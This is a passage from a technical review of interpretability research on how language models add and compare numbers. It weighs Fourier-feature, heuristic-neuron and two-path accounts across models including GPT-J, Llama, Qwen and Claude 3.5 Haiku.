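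Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, and they don't establish how the model turns 14 into February. Their experiments still show that a visible circle isn't necessarily the one a model uses to calculate. Hindupur and colleagues report a related mismatch when models compare numbers.

### Objections to the circular account

Nikankin and colleagues object that Zhou and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which may have learned a method that ordinary training doesn't produce. This is a fair criticism of the filtering experiments and of the claim that attention finds the last digit. It no longer counts against circular features in general, because Kantamneni and Tegmark, as well as Feucht and colleagues, found these features in models without fine-tuning and changed the models' answers by patching the features.

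Regular waves can also appear where no arithmetic takes place. *Convergent Evolution*, co-written by all four researchers behind the GPT-2-XL study, reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in how often each number occurs in text. The paper also compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer's, but a linear probe predicted the last digit from them no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer's vectors.

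A Fourier peak is weak evidence on its own because it shows only that the average vector for numbers ending in, for example, 5 differs from the average for those ending in 6. If numbers with the same last digit differ from one another much more than these averages do, the groups overlap and a probe can't separate them. But *Convergent Evolution* finds that probes can read remainders almost perfectly in pre-trained language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and patching shows that at least some of these models use the information.

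A more serious problem is that a helix for the sum doesn't show how the model produced it. The MLPs could look up each answer in a stored table and write it as a helix. They could also use the Pizza algorithm, which starts and ends with the same circles as the Clock algorithm. There is some reason to suspect that GPT-J uses Pizza, since its MLPs build the sum but have no built-in multiplication, and the small networks that relied on such MLPs tended to use Pizza. One could test for this by checking whether GPT-J's signal for the right answer weakens when the operands are on opposite sides of a circle.

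The multiplying neurons in Llama make it more plausible that the model uses angle-sum identities, but they don't prove it. Products of two readings can also implement rules such as "the first number is divisible by 5 and the second leaves a remainder of 1". To prove that Llama uses the identities, researchers would need to find the separate products, such as cos α cos β, and show that changing one of them has the predicted effect on the answer.

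Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but regard them as only part of a more complex mechanism. The helix's weaker results outside addition and subtraction support this view. But for addition, the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A remainder neuron is periodic by definition, and their indirect neuron for numbers 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50 has a period of 50. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to explain as periodic. If it belonged to a circle of period 100, it should also respond to results between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280.

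Researchers can also mistake an orderly method for a messy one by describing it in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reordered the numbers by exponent and found that the networks' number vectors used only a few frequencies and their neurons formed clear groups. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Some neurons that now look like unrelated rules might also turn out to be orderly, but researchers would have to find the right arrangement to show it.

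## How later models compare two numbers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct arranges numbers along a curve, as GPT-J does with its helix. But Hindupur and colleagues found that it picks the larger of two numbers mainly by how far each one lies along a straight line. They could change the model's answer by moving numbers along these lines, and they traced the comparison to a dozen neurons. This goes further than Hanna and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small, where removing the ordered layout of the years had little effect.

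### The position of the answer

The prompt gives one example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 83 and 52 is". Qwen answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. To map its internal states, the researchers took 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers with different first digits and used each pair in both orders, giving 2,000 prompts.

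Their main tool is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of a state thought to hold one quantity. Before each swap, the researchers work out what the model should answer if that part does hold the quantity. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. The 65% that Mueller and colleagues reported for the carry is an IIA score.

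In this task, a successful swap changes which position the model treats as holding the larger number, but not the number in that position. For example, if the researchers make the 12 in "12 and 61" look as large as 99 to the model, it answers 12.

Some mixed answers also suggest that the model first chooses a position and then copies the digits there. In one test, the clean pair was 55 and 70 and the corrupted pair was 55 and 33. The researchers ran the model on the corrupted pair but replaced the whole state at the last digit of the second number with the state from the clean pair, and the model answered 30. The 3 matches the first digit of 33, and the 0 matches the last digit of 70.

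Such swaps produced the right first digit in 98.0% of cases but the right whole number in only 11.5%. When the researchers swapped only the direction that holds the second number's size, the rates were 79.0% and 78.5%. That direction therefore seems to carry the number's size without its digits.

### Two numbers on one plane

Each token's state in Qwen is a list of 3,584 numbers, and a direction is a fixed set of weights that combines them into a single value. Hindupur and colleagues found some of their directions with PCA and others with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping its value between two inputs changes the answer as predicted. They trained on 128 examples and tested on 400 others.

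The model prepares the comparison in three steps:

1. By layer 13, the state at each number's position encodes that number's size along one direction. The value rises with the number, roughly as its logarithm does.
2. Head 14 in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies its size to the second number's position.
3. The copied size joins what is already in the residual stream there.

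If y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ the directions that hold them after the copy, and f₁ and f₂ the functions that turn numbers into distances along those directions, the relevant part of the state is

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

The two directions must differ for this to work. If the model added both sizes along the same direction, 83 and 52 would give the same total as 52 and 83, and the order would be lost. In Qwen, v₁ and v₂ are almost at right angles, so the pair becomes a point on a plane, with one coordinate for each number. A straight line across the plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.

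The table gives the IIA, scored on the first digit, for swaps at successive stages. "First" and "second" refer to the number that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| v₁ in the output of head 14 | 46.0% | 0.0% |
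| v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| v₁ and v₂, separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The whole plane, just before layer 14's MLP | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

By layer 14, swapping a two-dimensional plane works almost as well as swapping the full 3,584-dimensional state. Swapping the two directions separately works somewhat worse than swapping the plane, especially when the first number differs. The researchers describe the results as similar and conclude that the model simply adds the two sizes, but the 13.5-point gap means this formula may not capture everything the model does.

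In the first two rows, swapping one direction at the first number's position works in 94.0% of cases, while swapping the whole state works in only 7.2%. This is puzzling because the whole state includes that direction. The rest of the state may contain information that counteracts the swap. Training may also have found a direction that forces the right output in a way the model doesn't normally use. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can find such shortcuts. One search with only 16 training examples reached 100% on those examples but 68.8% on new ones.

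The direction is probably real. A second search from a different starting point found nearly the same one, and positions along it follow the size of the number, although the training did not require this. When the researchers moved the state to 81 points on the plane, each matching a pair of typical values such as 35 and 75, the model's choice between the two numbers changed roughly at the predicted dividing line.

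Head 14 may not be the only route, since some comparison seems to begin before it acts. At the second number's position, a direction that the researchers trained on layer 13 already partly encoded which number was larger, so they used the main PCA direction for v₂ instead. They didn't trace the earlier route.

### Local comparisons and a global answer

Qwen uses two layers of MLP neurons to read the answer from the plane, although a single neuron could in principle do this by checking which side of the line the point is on.

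In layer 14, neurons respond only in limited regions of the plane. Some, such as neuron 6150, mainly detect that the numbers lie in a certain range. Others, such as neuron 9459, respond when the second number is larger, but only within a limited range, and others respond when the two numbers are close together. As in Llama, each neuron in Qwen multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so one reading can switch the neuron off outside its region.

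Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. They are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is larger, across the whole range of two-digit numbers. Several of them write to one direction in the residual stream, which then holds the answer as one of two values. Swapping the value along that direction worked 100% of the time when the first number differed, which is the setting the researchers had trained the direction on. It worked only 65.5% of the time when the second number differed, so the model may store the answer somewhat differently in the two settings.

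No single neuron in GPT-2 small could compare two years, because the second year was the output and each neuron adds one fixed vector. In Qwen's task, both numbers are in the prompt and the neurons only have to signal one of two positions, so a single neuron can make the whole comparison.

Hindupur and colleagues used attribution patching on all 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs to find the ones that matter. They ranked the neurons once for prompts where the first number differed and once for prompts where the second did. Twelve neurons were in the top 20 of both rankings, six in each layer.

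They then swapped the plane again but held these 12 neurons at the values they had without the swap. If the swap affects the comparison through these neurons, holding them fixed should remove much of its effect, and the IIA did fall significantly. As a control, they also held 12 random neurons fixed.

The freezing test shows that these neurons carry much of the swap's effect from the plane to the answer. The model may not need them, though, since other parts might take over if they were missing. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that the parts they found are sufficient to change the answer.

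This mechanism has features of both an algorithm and a bag of heuristics. One can write it as a procedure that treats every pair the same way: encode both sizes, bring them together, compare them, and name the position of the larger. But the neurons that begin the comparison are narrow detectors, much like those Nikankin and colleagues found for addition. The swaps show that these neurons take their input from the same two quantities. Maps of layer 14's neurons couldn't establish this alone, and a researcher who had looked only at them might have described a collection of unrelated rules.

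The number pairs in the swaps have different first digits, so the tens digit alone determines which number is larger. The swaps therefore don't test how Qwen compares 83 with 87, although it gets such pairs right. The researchers used three-digit numbers only to check the first step, where the size direction had an IIA of 86% in one search and 80% in another. They also studied only one model.

### Three numbers

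For a list such as 36, 83 and 52, Qwen could in principle wait until the end and compare all three. Hindupur and colleagues found that it instead keeps a running record. At each number, it works out whether that number is the largest so far, and stores the answer as a yes or a no:

- At 83, it compares 83 with 36 and stores a yes.
- At 52, attention heads bring in the sizes of 36 and 83. The three sizes add up along three directions, layer 14's neurons make local comparisons, and the model stores a no.
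- At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number, here 83.

In a rising list such as 36, 52 and 83, both later numbers would get a yes, so the model also has to pick out the last yes. The researchers suggest that it may check the numbers from last to first, but they haven't worked out how the head finds the right position.

The evidence is weaker here than for pairs. Swaps rarely changed the answer when the first or second number differed, so IIA wasn't very useful. The researchers instead measured how far a swap moved the logits towards the predicted answer, relative to the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. By this measure, the size directions and the stored answers both affect the output. Changing the second number had little effect at the third number's position, presumably because the model had already compared the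 second number with the first.

### Quantities with units

Quantities with units are harder to compare than plain numbers, because the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

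They measure how close a comparison is with the logarithm of the ratio between the quantities, which they call the quantity margin. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in metres, then

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, in base-10 logarithms, the difference between the numbers is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96, and the difference between the units is −2 − 0 = −2. These almost cancel, leaving a margin of about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

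All the models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. The pattern held for lengths and masses, in metric and imperial units, and for different wordings. It also held even though Qwen3's tokeniser mostly splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3's into groups of three.

A model that converted both quantities to metres imprecisely would also make most of its mistakes near zero. To test for heuristics, Sasaki and colleagues looked for simple quantities that predict the model's preferences, including its mistaken ones. They defined a preference as the difference between the average log probabilities the model gives the two possible answers. They fitted linear formulas, called surrogate models, to 20,000 examples and tested them on 5,000 others.

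The table shows results for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. R² is the share of the variation in preferences that a surrogate explains. The last column covers margins between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| What the surrogate uses | R², all examples | R², near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
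| Whether the number and unit differences exceed various thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| The exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

Near the boundary, the two crude cues in the first row predict the model's preferences far better than the true margin does. These cues are the same for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", so a model that used only them would give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

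The comparison between 0.763 and 0.022 is somewhat unfair to the true margin, because the surrogate in the first row uses only the direction of each difference, while the one in the last row uses the margin's exact size. A linear formula predicts almost no preference from a margin as small as −0.04, so it would poorly fit a model that correctly and confidently chose 1.2 m. The exact number and unit differences have the same problem and score only 0.063. A fairer test would have included the direction of the true margin, which none of the surrogates used.

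The cues' score of 0.763 is still informative. It should be lower if the model reliably switched its answer between 110 cm and 130 cm, because the two cues couldn't predict that switch. But part of the score may come from pairs with the same unit, such as 5 cm and 6 cm, where the larger number is always the right answer. Separate results for pairs with different units would show how much the cues explain when they conflict.

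The two cues also predict poorly near the boundary for lengths that mix metric and imperial units. Their R² there was −0.060, worse than always predicting the average preference. That may be because some of these units, such as the yard and the metre, are almost the same size, so knowing which unit is larger doesn't help much. A surrogate with every cue the researchers had defined reached an R² of 0.636.

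### Swapping the number and unit differences

Sasaki and colleagues next used DAS to find parts of the model's state that hold the number difference and the unit difference. They took the number difference from one question and the unit difference from another, and predicted the answer from their sum.

For example, the number difference in "110 cm or 1 m" is 2.04, and the unit difference in "9000 mm or 2 m" is −3. The first quantity is larger in both questions, but these two differences add up to −0.96, so a successful swap should make the model choose the second quantity.

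In Qwen3-4B-Base, swaps at the end of the second unit produced the predicted answer in 88–94% of cases in the four layers for which the paper gives exact figures, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers repeated the search with other quantities, such as the two lengths on a common scale or the four separate numbers and unit sizes, swaps also did better than chance but consistently worse than swaps of the two differences. The order was the same in other models and for other kinds of units.

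Sasaki and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that a bag of heuristics explains the models' behaviour better than exact conversion alone. When the cues conflict, accuracy falls and crude cues predict the models' preferences. The internal state also seems to represent the number and unit differences more directly than the converted lengths.

The swaps support only part of this conclusion. They are evidence against a method that converts each quantity to metres and then compares the results. But the number difference plus the unit difference equals the true margin, so a model that added them accurately would always be right. Such a model would be using an algorithm with two definite intermediate quantities, and the swaps would work on it too. The case for heuristics therefore depends on the errors and the surrogates.

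The researchers also define a heuristic broadly, as any comparison rule based on simple cues that gives a wrong answer for at least one pair. They say their methods don't identify a unique mechanism. Each swap replaced 512 directions per quantity, compared with one direction for each number in Qwen2.5, which gave training many more ways to produce a swap that worked. The results were similar with 128 directions per quantity.

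When a model can write out its working, it may convert the units. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 wrote that the first is 45.97 mm and chose the second. The heuristics apply to answers given without written working.

### Numbers in mixed notation

Models have a similar problem when one number is in scientific notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models got every comparison right when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation, seven open models of seven to eight billion parameters got only 50–70% right, where guessing would get 50%.

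The researchers also trained a linear probe on each open model's internal state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. The probes were right at least 93.5% of the time. The table compares the probes with the models' own answers on 1,600 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on this task.

| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe |
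|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 92.1%, and both made more mistakes when the numbers were close. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested more recent models on a related task and found that Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably compare longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 could.

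The probe might find the sizes of both numbers in the state and do a comparison that the model itself doesn't. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this. They trained other probes to estimate each number's size, then compared the two estimates. This worked badly when the larger number was less than twice the smaller, and no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other. In four of the seven models, the direct comparison probe did much better on close numbers, so those models seem to hold the result of a comparison as well as the two sizes.

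The low scores for the models' own answers partly reflect the prompt, which contained one solved example. Llama-2 always chose the position of the right answer in that example, and its choice switched when the example was reversed. Mistral showed a similar but weaker tendency. Both models may have represented the correct comparison internally but still copied the answer's position from the example.

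The probes, however, read the state from a prompt without any example, so the two columns don't come from exactly the same runs. The example might also have changed the internal comparison. With up to five solved examples, the open models' answers improved but stayed near chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other.

Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models to see whether better internal comparisons lead to better answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. When the training also rewarded a state from which the probe could read the comparison, average accuracy reached 94.8%. Accuracy improved in six of the seven models and fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

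This suggests a link between the internal comparison and the answer, at least after training. It doesn't show that the original models use the comparison the probe reads, because the researchers didn't change that signal during a run to see whether the answer changed. They acknowledge this limit.

### Putting both quantities on one scale

The tasks with units and mixed notation require an extra step. Before a model can use a plane like the one in Qwen2.5, it has to combine 110 with "cm", or 5.7 with 10². If the unit or exponent doesn't affect the size passed to the procedure that Hindupur and colleagues describe, the procedure could work perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

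This makes the three results easier to reconcile. For plain two-digit numbers, the swaps give direct evidence that an orderly comparison runs through narrow neurons. For quantities with units, Sasaki and colleagues show that the output often follows crude cues when the comparison is close, but they haven't looked at individual neurons or attention heads. For mixed notation, Yuchi and colleagues show that the model's state can contain the right comparison even when its answer is wrong.

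In comparisons involving units, as with mixed notation, information that a researcher can read from the model's state may have little influence on its answers. In a preliminary test on Qwen3-4B-Base, Sasaki and colleagues could decode the true margin from a middle layer, much better as a logarithm than as a difference in metres. Yet near the boundary, the margin predicted the model's preferences poorly.

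None of the three studies tests whether the same neurons compare plain numbers and quantities with units. A researcher could find the size directions in Qwen2.5 using plain numbers, then give the model "110 cm or 1.2 m" and read the two positions on the plane. If the positions match those of 110 and 1.2, the unit must affect the answer in some other way, perhaps as a separate cue. If they match those of 110 and 120, the model has converted the units before comparing, and its mistakes on close pairs probably come from imprecise conversion.

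## Judging whether the mechanism is an algorithm or a bag of heuristics

The way Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 can be described as either an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that one path through the model estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. The parts of each path look like narrow heuristics, but together they produce the exact answer, 95.

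### Two paths to 95

When the model adds 36 and 59, features on the last-digit path for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92 in the same way. Late features then combine the two results into 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports a further path of intermediate precision for the same sum.

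The researchers call the features in the middle lookup tables, because each links a pair of inputs to a property of the sum, like an entry in the table of single-digit sums that children learn by heart. Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs this step. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input score s is above zero, and each operand adds its own separate amount to the score. Then

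s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four amounts. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one score on the right is positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. It can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands, but it can if earlier features have already detected particular pairs.

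This restriction applies to the features the researchers trained, but not to every kind of neuron. Llama's neurons multiply two values read from the residual stream. For example, if a and b are whole numbers, the product (a + b − 4) × (6 − a − b) is positive only when a + b is 5. A model with such neurons could do in one step what Haiku's features seem to do in two.

To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of selected features in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing those for the final 9 gave 91. Both answers are in the nineties, which supports the idea of two separate paths. The last digits are harder to explain. The 8 could come from adding 9 to itself, but then the second answer should have been 92, and the researchers warn against reading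 much into it.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The volumes count up from 1959, so the last two digits of the year come from 36 + 59. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 features with features for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a 39-minute period that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45.

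The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer, but other features detect that the expression continues, and the 9 then contributes to the correct answer, 27. Haiku's addition features are therefore useful beyond simple sums, but as with greater-than, they could still be a memorised table that the model uses in many contexts.

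Haiku's explanation of how it adds does not help identify the mechanism. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain addition from people's written explanations, but has to learn to add in a single step without such guidance.

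### What the tracing can miss

The features in these paths belong to a replacement model. Its main part is a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all of the original model's MLPs. It resembles the transcoders trained on GPT-2 small, except that one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of every later layer. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and it reproduces the MLP outputs with an error of 21.7%.

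Errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP at once. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term for the part of each MLP's output that the replacement model fails to reproduce, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These changes guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models calculate in the same way. They then measure how much each active feature contributes to later ones, remove the weak contributions, and group similar features by hand.

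The resulting diagram doesn't show why attention heads attend where they do, or what the error terms contain. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers.

The transcoder may make the model's rules look narrower than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder might split one general addition feature into many narrow ones. The swap that turned 1995 into 1998 is better evidence than the diagram, because the researchers made it in the original model and predicted the new digit.

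### How two rough answers can be exact

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the only possible sum ending in 5 is 95.

This calculation doesn't require carrying a 1, but the estimate has to be off by less than 5, because the nearest wrong answers with the correct last digit are 10 above and 10 below the right one. Suppose a model estimates a sum by rounding both operands to the nearest ten and adding them. For 14 + 14, the estimate is 20. The correct last digit is 8, and the closest number to 20 that ends in 8 is 18, so the model answers 18 instead of 28.

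If it rounds to the nearest five instead, the estimate is 30 and the closest candidate is 28, which is correct. This version works for every pair of whole numbers, because rounding changes each operand by at most 2 and the estimate is therefore off by at most 4. Whether the two-path design is an exact procedure or an error-prone rule of thumb thus depends on how finely it rounds. To find out which one Haiku resembles, researchers would need to measure how precise its size path is across all sums.

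### Separate circuits for separate digits

Baeumel and colleagues propose that separate groups of neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units digits. The units group resembles Haiku's last-digit path, but their account has separate groups for the tens and hundreds instead of Haiku's estimate of the whole sum.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of these groups. If so, Nikankin and colleagues described the neurons correctly but missed how they fit together.

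Some of the evidence does not fit the proposal neatly. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from one sum into another in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 78.9 percentage points. The intended answer, with only the units digit changed, gained 30.9 points, and the answer with the tens digit also changed gained 10.6. All the possible mixtures of digits from the two sums gained 49.1 points in total, so about 30 points must have gone to answers outside this set. Copying the hundreds group worked better, but about 25 points still went to answers outside the set.

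If the adder were fully modular, copying the neurons would move nearly all of the probability to the intended answer. The shortfall may mean that the groups of neurons interact, or that copying a large share of the neurons puts the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

The researchers also compared activation patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. In layer 15, the units group's similarity averaged 0.84 for pairs of sums with the same units calculation and 0.72 for random pairs. By layer 24, the figures were 0.58 and 0.34. We would expect somewhat higher similarity for the matching pairs, because the researchers chose these neurons for their ability to tell such calculations apart.

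Carries are still the main thing left to explain. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578, the answer 528, which has the new tens digit but no carry, gained far more probability than 628, which has both. This matches their test on the units. They also don't explain how the model combines three digits into one token. An estimate of the whole sum, like Haiku's, could help with both, but Llama and Claude may not add in the same way.

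### Tests that could separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions, though some of the differences are matters of degree.

| Test | If the model follows one procedure | If it combines narrow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness over the whole range | Every sum is right, apart from occasional noise | Some sums fail because the rules don't single out the answer |
| Setting an intermediate quantity | The answer changes as predicted, whatever the sum | The change works on some sums and fails on others |
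| Using the same parts | The same steps apply to every pair of numbers | Different numbers depend on unrelated parts |
| Pattern of errors | One faulty step explains most errors | Errors depend on the particular numbers |
| Length of the full description | Short, and grows little as the range grows | Long, with more rules for more numbers |

Qwen2.5 is the most exact, getting all 8,010 comparisons of two-digit numbers correct, but enough narrow rules could also cover that range. For addition, Llama 3 8B got 100% in the tests by Baeumel and colleagues and 97% in those by Nikankin and colleagues. Carries may explain the difference, since Baeumel and colleagues excluded them, but so may the worked example they put in each prompt. Testing sums with and without carries using the same prompt would show whether carries are the reason.

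Testing pairs of numbers that never appeared together in training would be more informative. Nanda and colleagues could do this with their small network because they controlled its training data. For a language model, researchers would first have to search an enormous amount of training text for each sum.

Much more evidence comes from experiments that set intermediate quantities. Feucht and colleagues changed a sum's position on Llama's circles and generally got the intended answer, but only with a signal ten times the normal strength. Hindupur and colleagues controlled Qwen's comparisons by moving numbers along two directions. Changing the supposed carry in Llama-3.1 8B worked less well, at 65%. A natural next test in Haiku would replace "near 92" with "near 62" and leave the last-digit path alone. If the two paths work as described, the model should answer 65, and the same method should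 work for other sums.

Whether a model uses the same parts for every sum is hard to judge. School addition also relies on memorised facts, so using different facts for different digits doesn't count against an algorithm. School addition is general because it uses one table of digit sums in every column. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found are largely distinct, so Llama may have learned a separate table for each column. This duplication may be necessary, because a model that answers in one pass can't reuse the same neurons to work through the columns one at a time and has to work on them in parallel.

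Addition and subtraction also seem to use different neurons within these groups. Among the 100 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, the overlap between the two operations averaged 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Nikankin and colleagues found a much higher average overlap, 54%, between the lists they compared, but they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer and included more of them. The result of this test therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the neurons.

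Errors would be a good test if researchers looked at which sums fail as well as by how much. A count of answers that are off by 10, like the one by Zhou and colleagues, doesn't separate the accounts. Two well-chosen sums already do better:

| Faulty mechanism | Likely answer to 36 + 59 | Likely answer to 14 + 14 |
|---|---|---|
| School addition that drops the carry | 85 | 28, which is correct |
| Rounding to the nearest ten, plus an exact last digit | 95 or 105 | 18 |
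| Clock algorithm with noise on the long circle | 85 or 105 | 18 or 38 |

A model that drops carries should make mistakes only on sums that need a carry, and its answers should be too small. A model using a noisy Clock algorithm should make mistakes in both directions, with or without a carry. If the errors fit neither pattern but the same few pairs of numbers fail every time, narrow rules become more likely.

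The length of the description matters because any method that covers a finite range could in principle be a table. A full table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 5,050 entries, ignoring the order of the numbers. The two-path method with rounding to the nearest five needs only 286 entries, 55 for pairs of last digits and 231 for pairs of rounded numbers. But the table of rounded pairs grows with the size of the numbers, whereas school addition needs only the 55 digit pairs and a rule for carrying.

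A short description of the mechanism is useful only if it reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced neuron inputs in GPT-J with fitted waves and kept about 75% of the performance. One could test heuristics the same way by switching each neuron on or off according to its label and counting how many answers stay the same. Running both tests on the same model and the same sums would show which description reproduces more of the model's behavior for its length.

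### When a collection of votes is an algorithm

The lack of order among the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe doesn't settle the matter, because independent rules in no particular order can still add up to an algorithm. The remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7 identify every number from 0 to 104, and we can add numbers by adding their remainders:

| | Remainder on division by 3 | By 5 | By 7 |
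|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 59 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum, after removing full multiples | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The only number in the range with remainders 2, 0 and 4 is 95. Each column independently narrows the answer but leaves many possibilities, and we can calculate the columns in any order. This is still plainly an algorithm, because the same rule applies to every pair of numbers and the result is always right as long as the sum stays in the range.

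If a model worked like this, a researcher who plotted its neurons would see a bag of remainder rules. The same could happen with a helix. For example, a neuron might calculate cos(36° × (a + b − 5)) and activate only when the cosine is above 0.9. The cosine is 1 for sums ending in 5 but only 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron would be inactive for those. The program that Nikankin and colleagues used would label this neuron as a rule for sums ending in 5. The label would be accurate, but it would not show that the neuron calculates its output from a position on a circle.

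Ameisen and colleagues see a similar connection. Some important features in their diagrams have maps like those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with waves. Ameisen and colleagues regard the rough and precise paths in Haiku as essentially versions of the same method, though they accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

### Why the narrow rules may still be the better description

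Some features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and Ameisen and colleagues say these can't be described in terms of waves. They find that almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers. In their view, the model uses several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent program with a single confident result.

The remainder method above works only because its three votes are always right and together always determine the answer. The heuristic neurons in Llama are less reliable, so the model needs extra, overlapping rules. We can't tell whether it will get a sum right without adding up the votes, whereas an algorithm should let us predict the answer from the procedure alone.

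Models' mistakes may also follow from cues. When Sasaki and colleagues asked models to compare close quantities with units, crude cues predicted the models' preferences better than the true difference did. Relying on such cues wouldn't be an algorithm for comparing lengths, though one could call it an algorithm for combining cues.

Part of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. If any fixed sequence of operations counts, every trained network runs an algorithm, and the term doesn't distinguish one mechanism from another. A stricter definition requires one finite description that works for numbers of every length. Llama-3's one-step answers can't show that, because its longest number tokens have three digits. Between these extremes, we can reasonably ask whether a description shorter than the list of rules predicts the model's answers on new sums and after interventions.

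### The claim that everything is a heuristic

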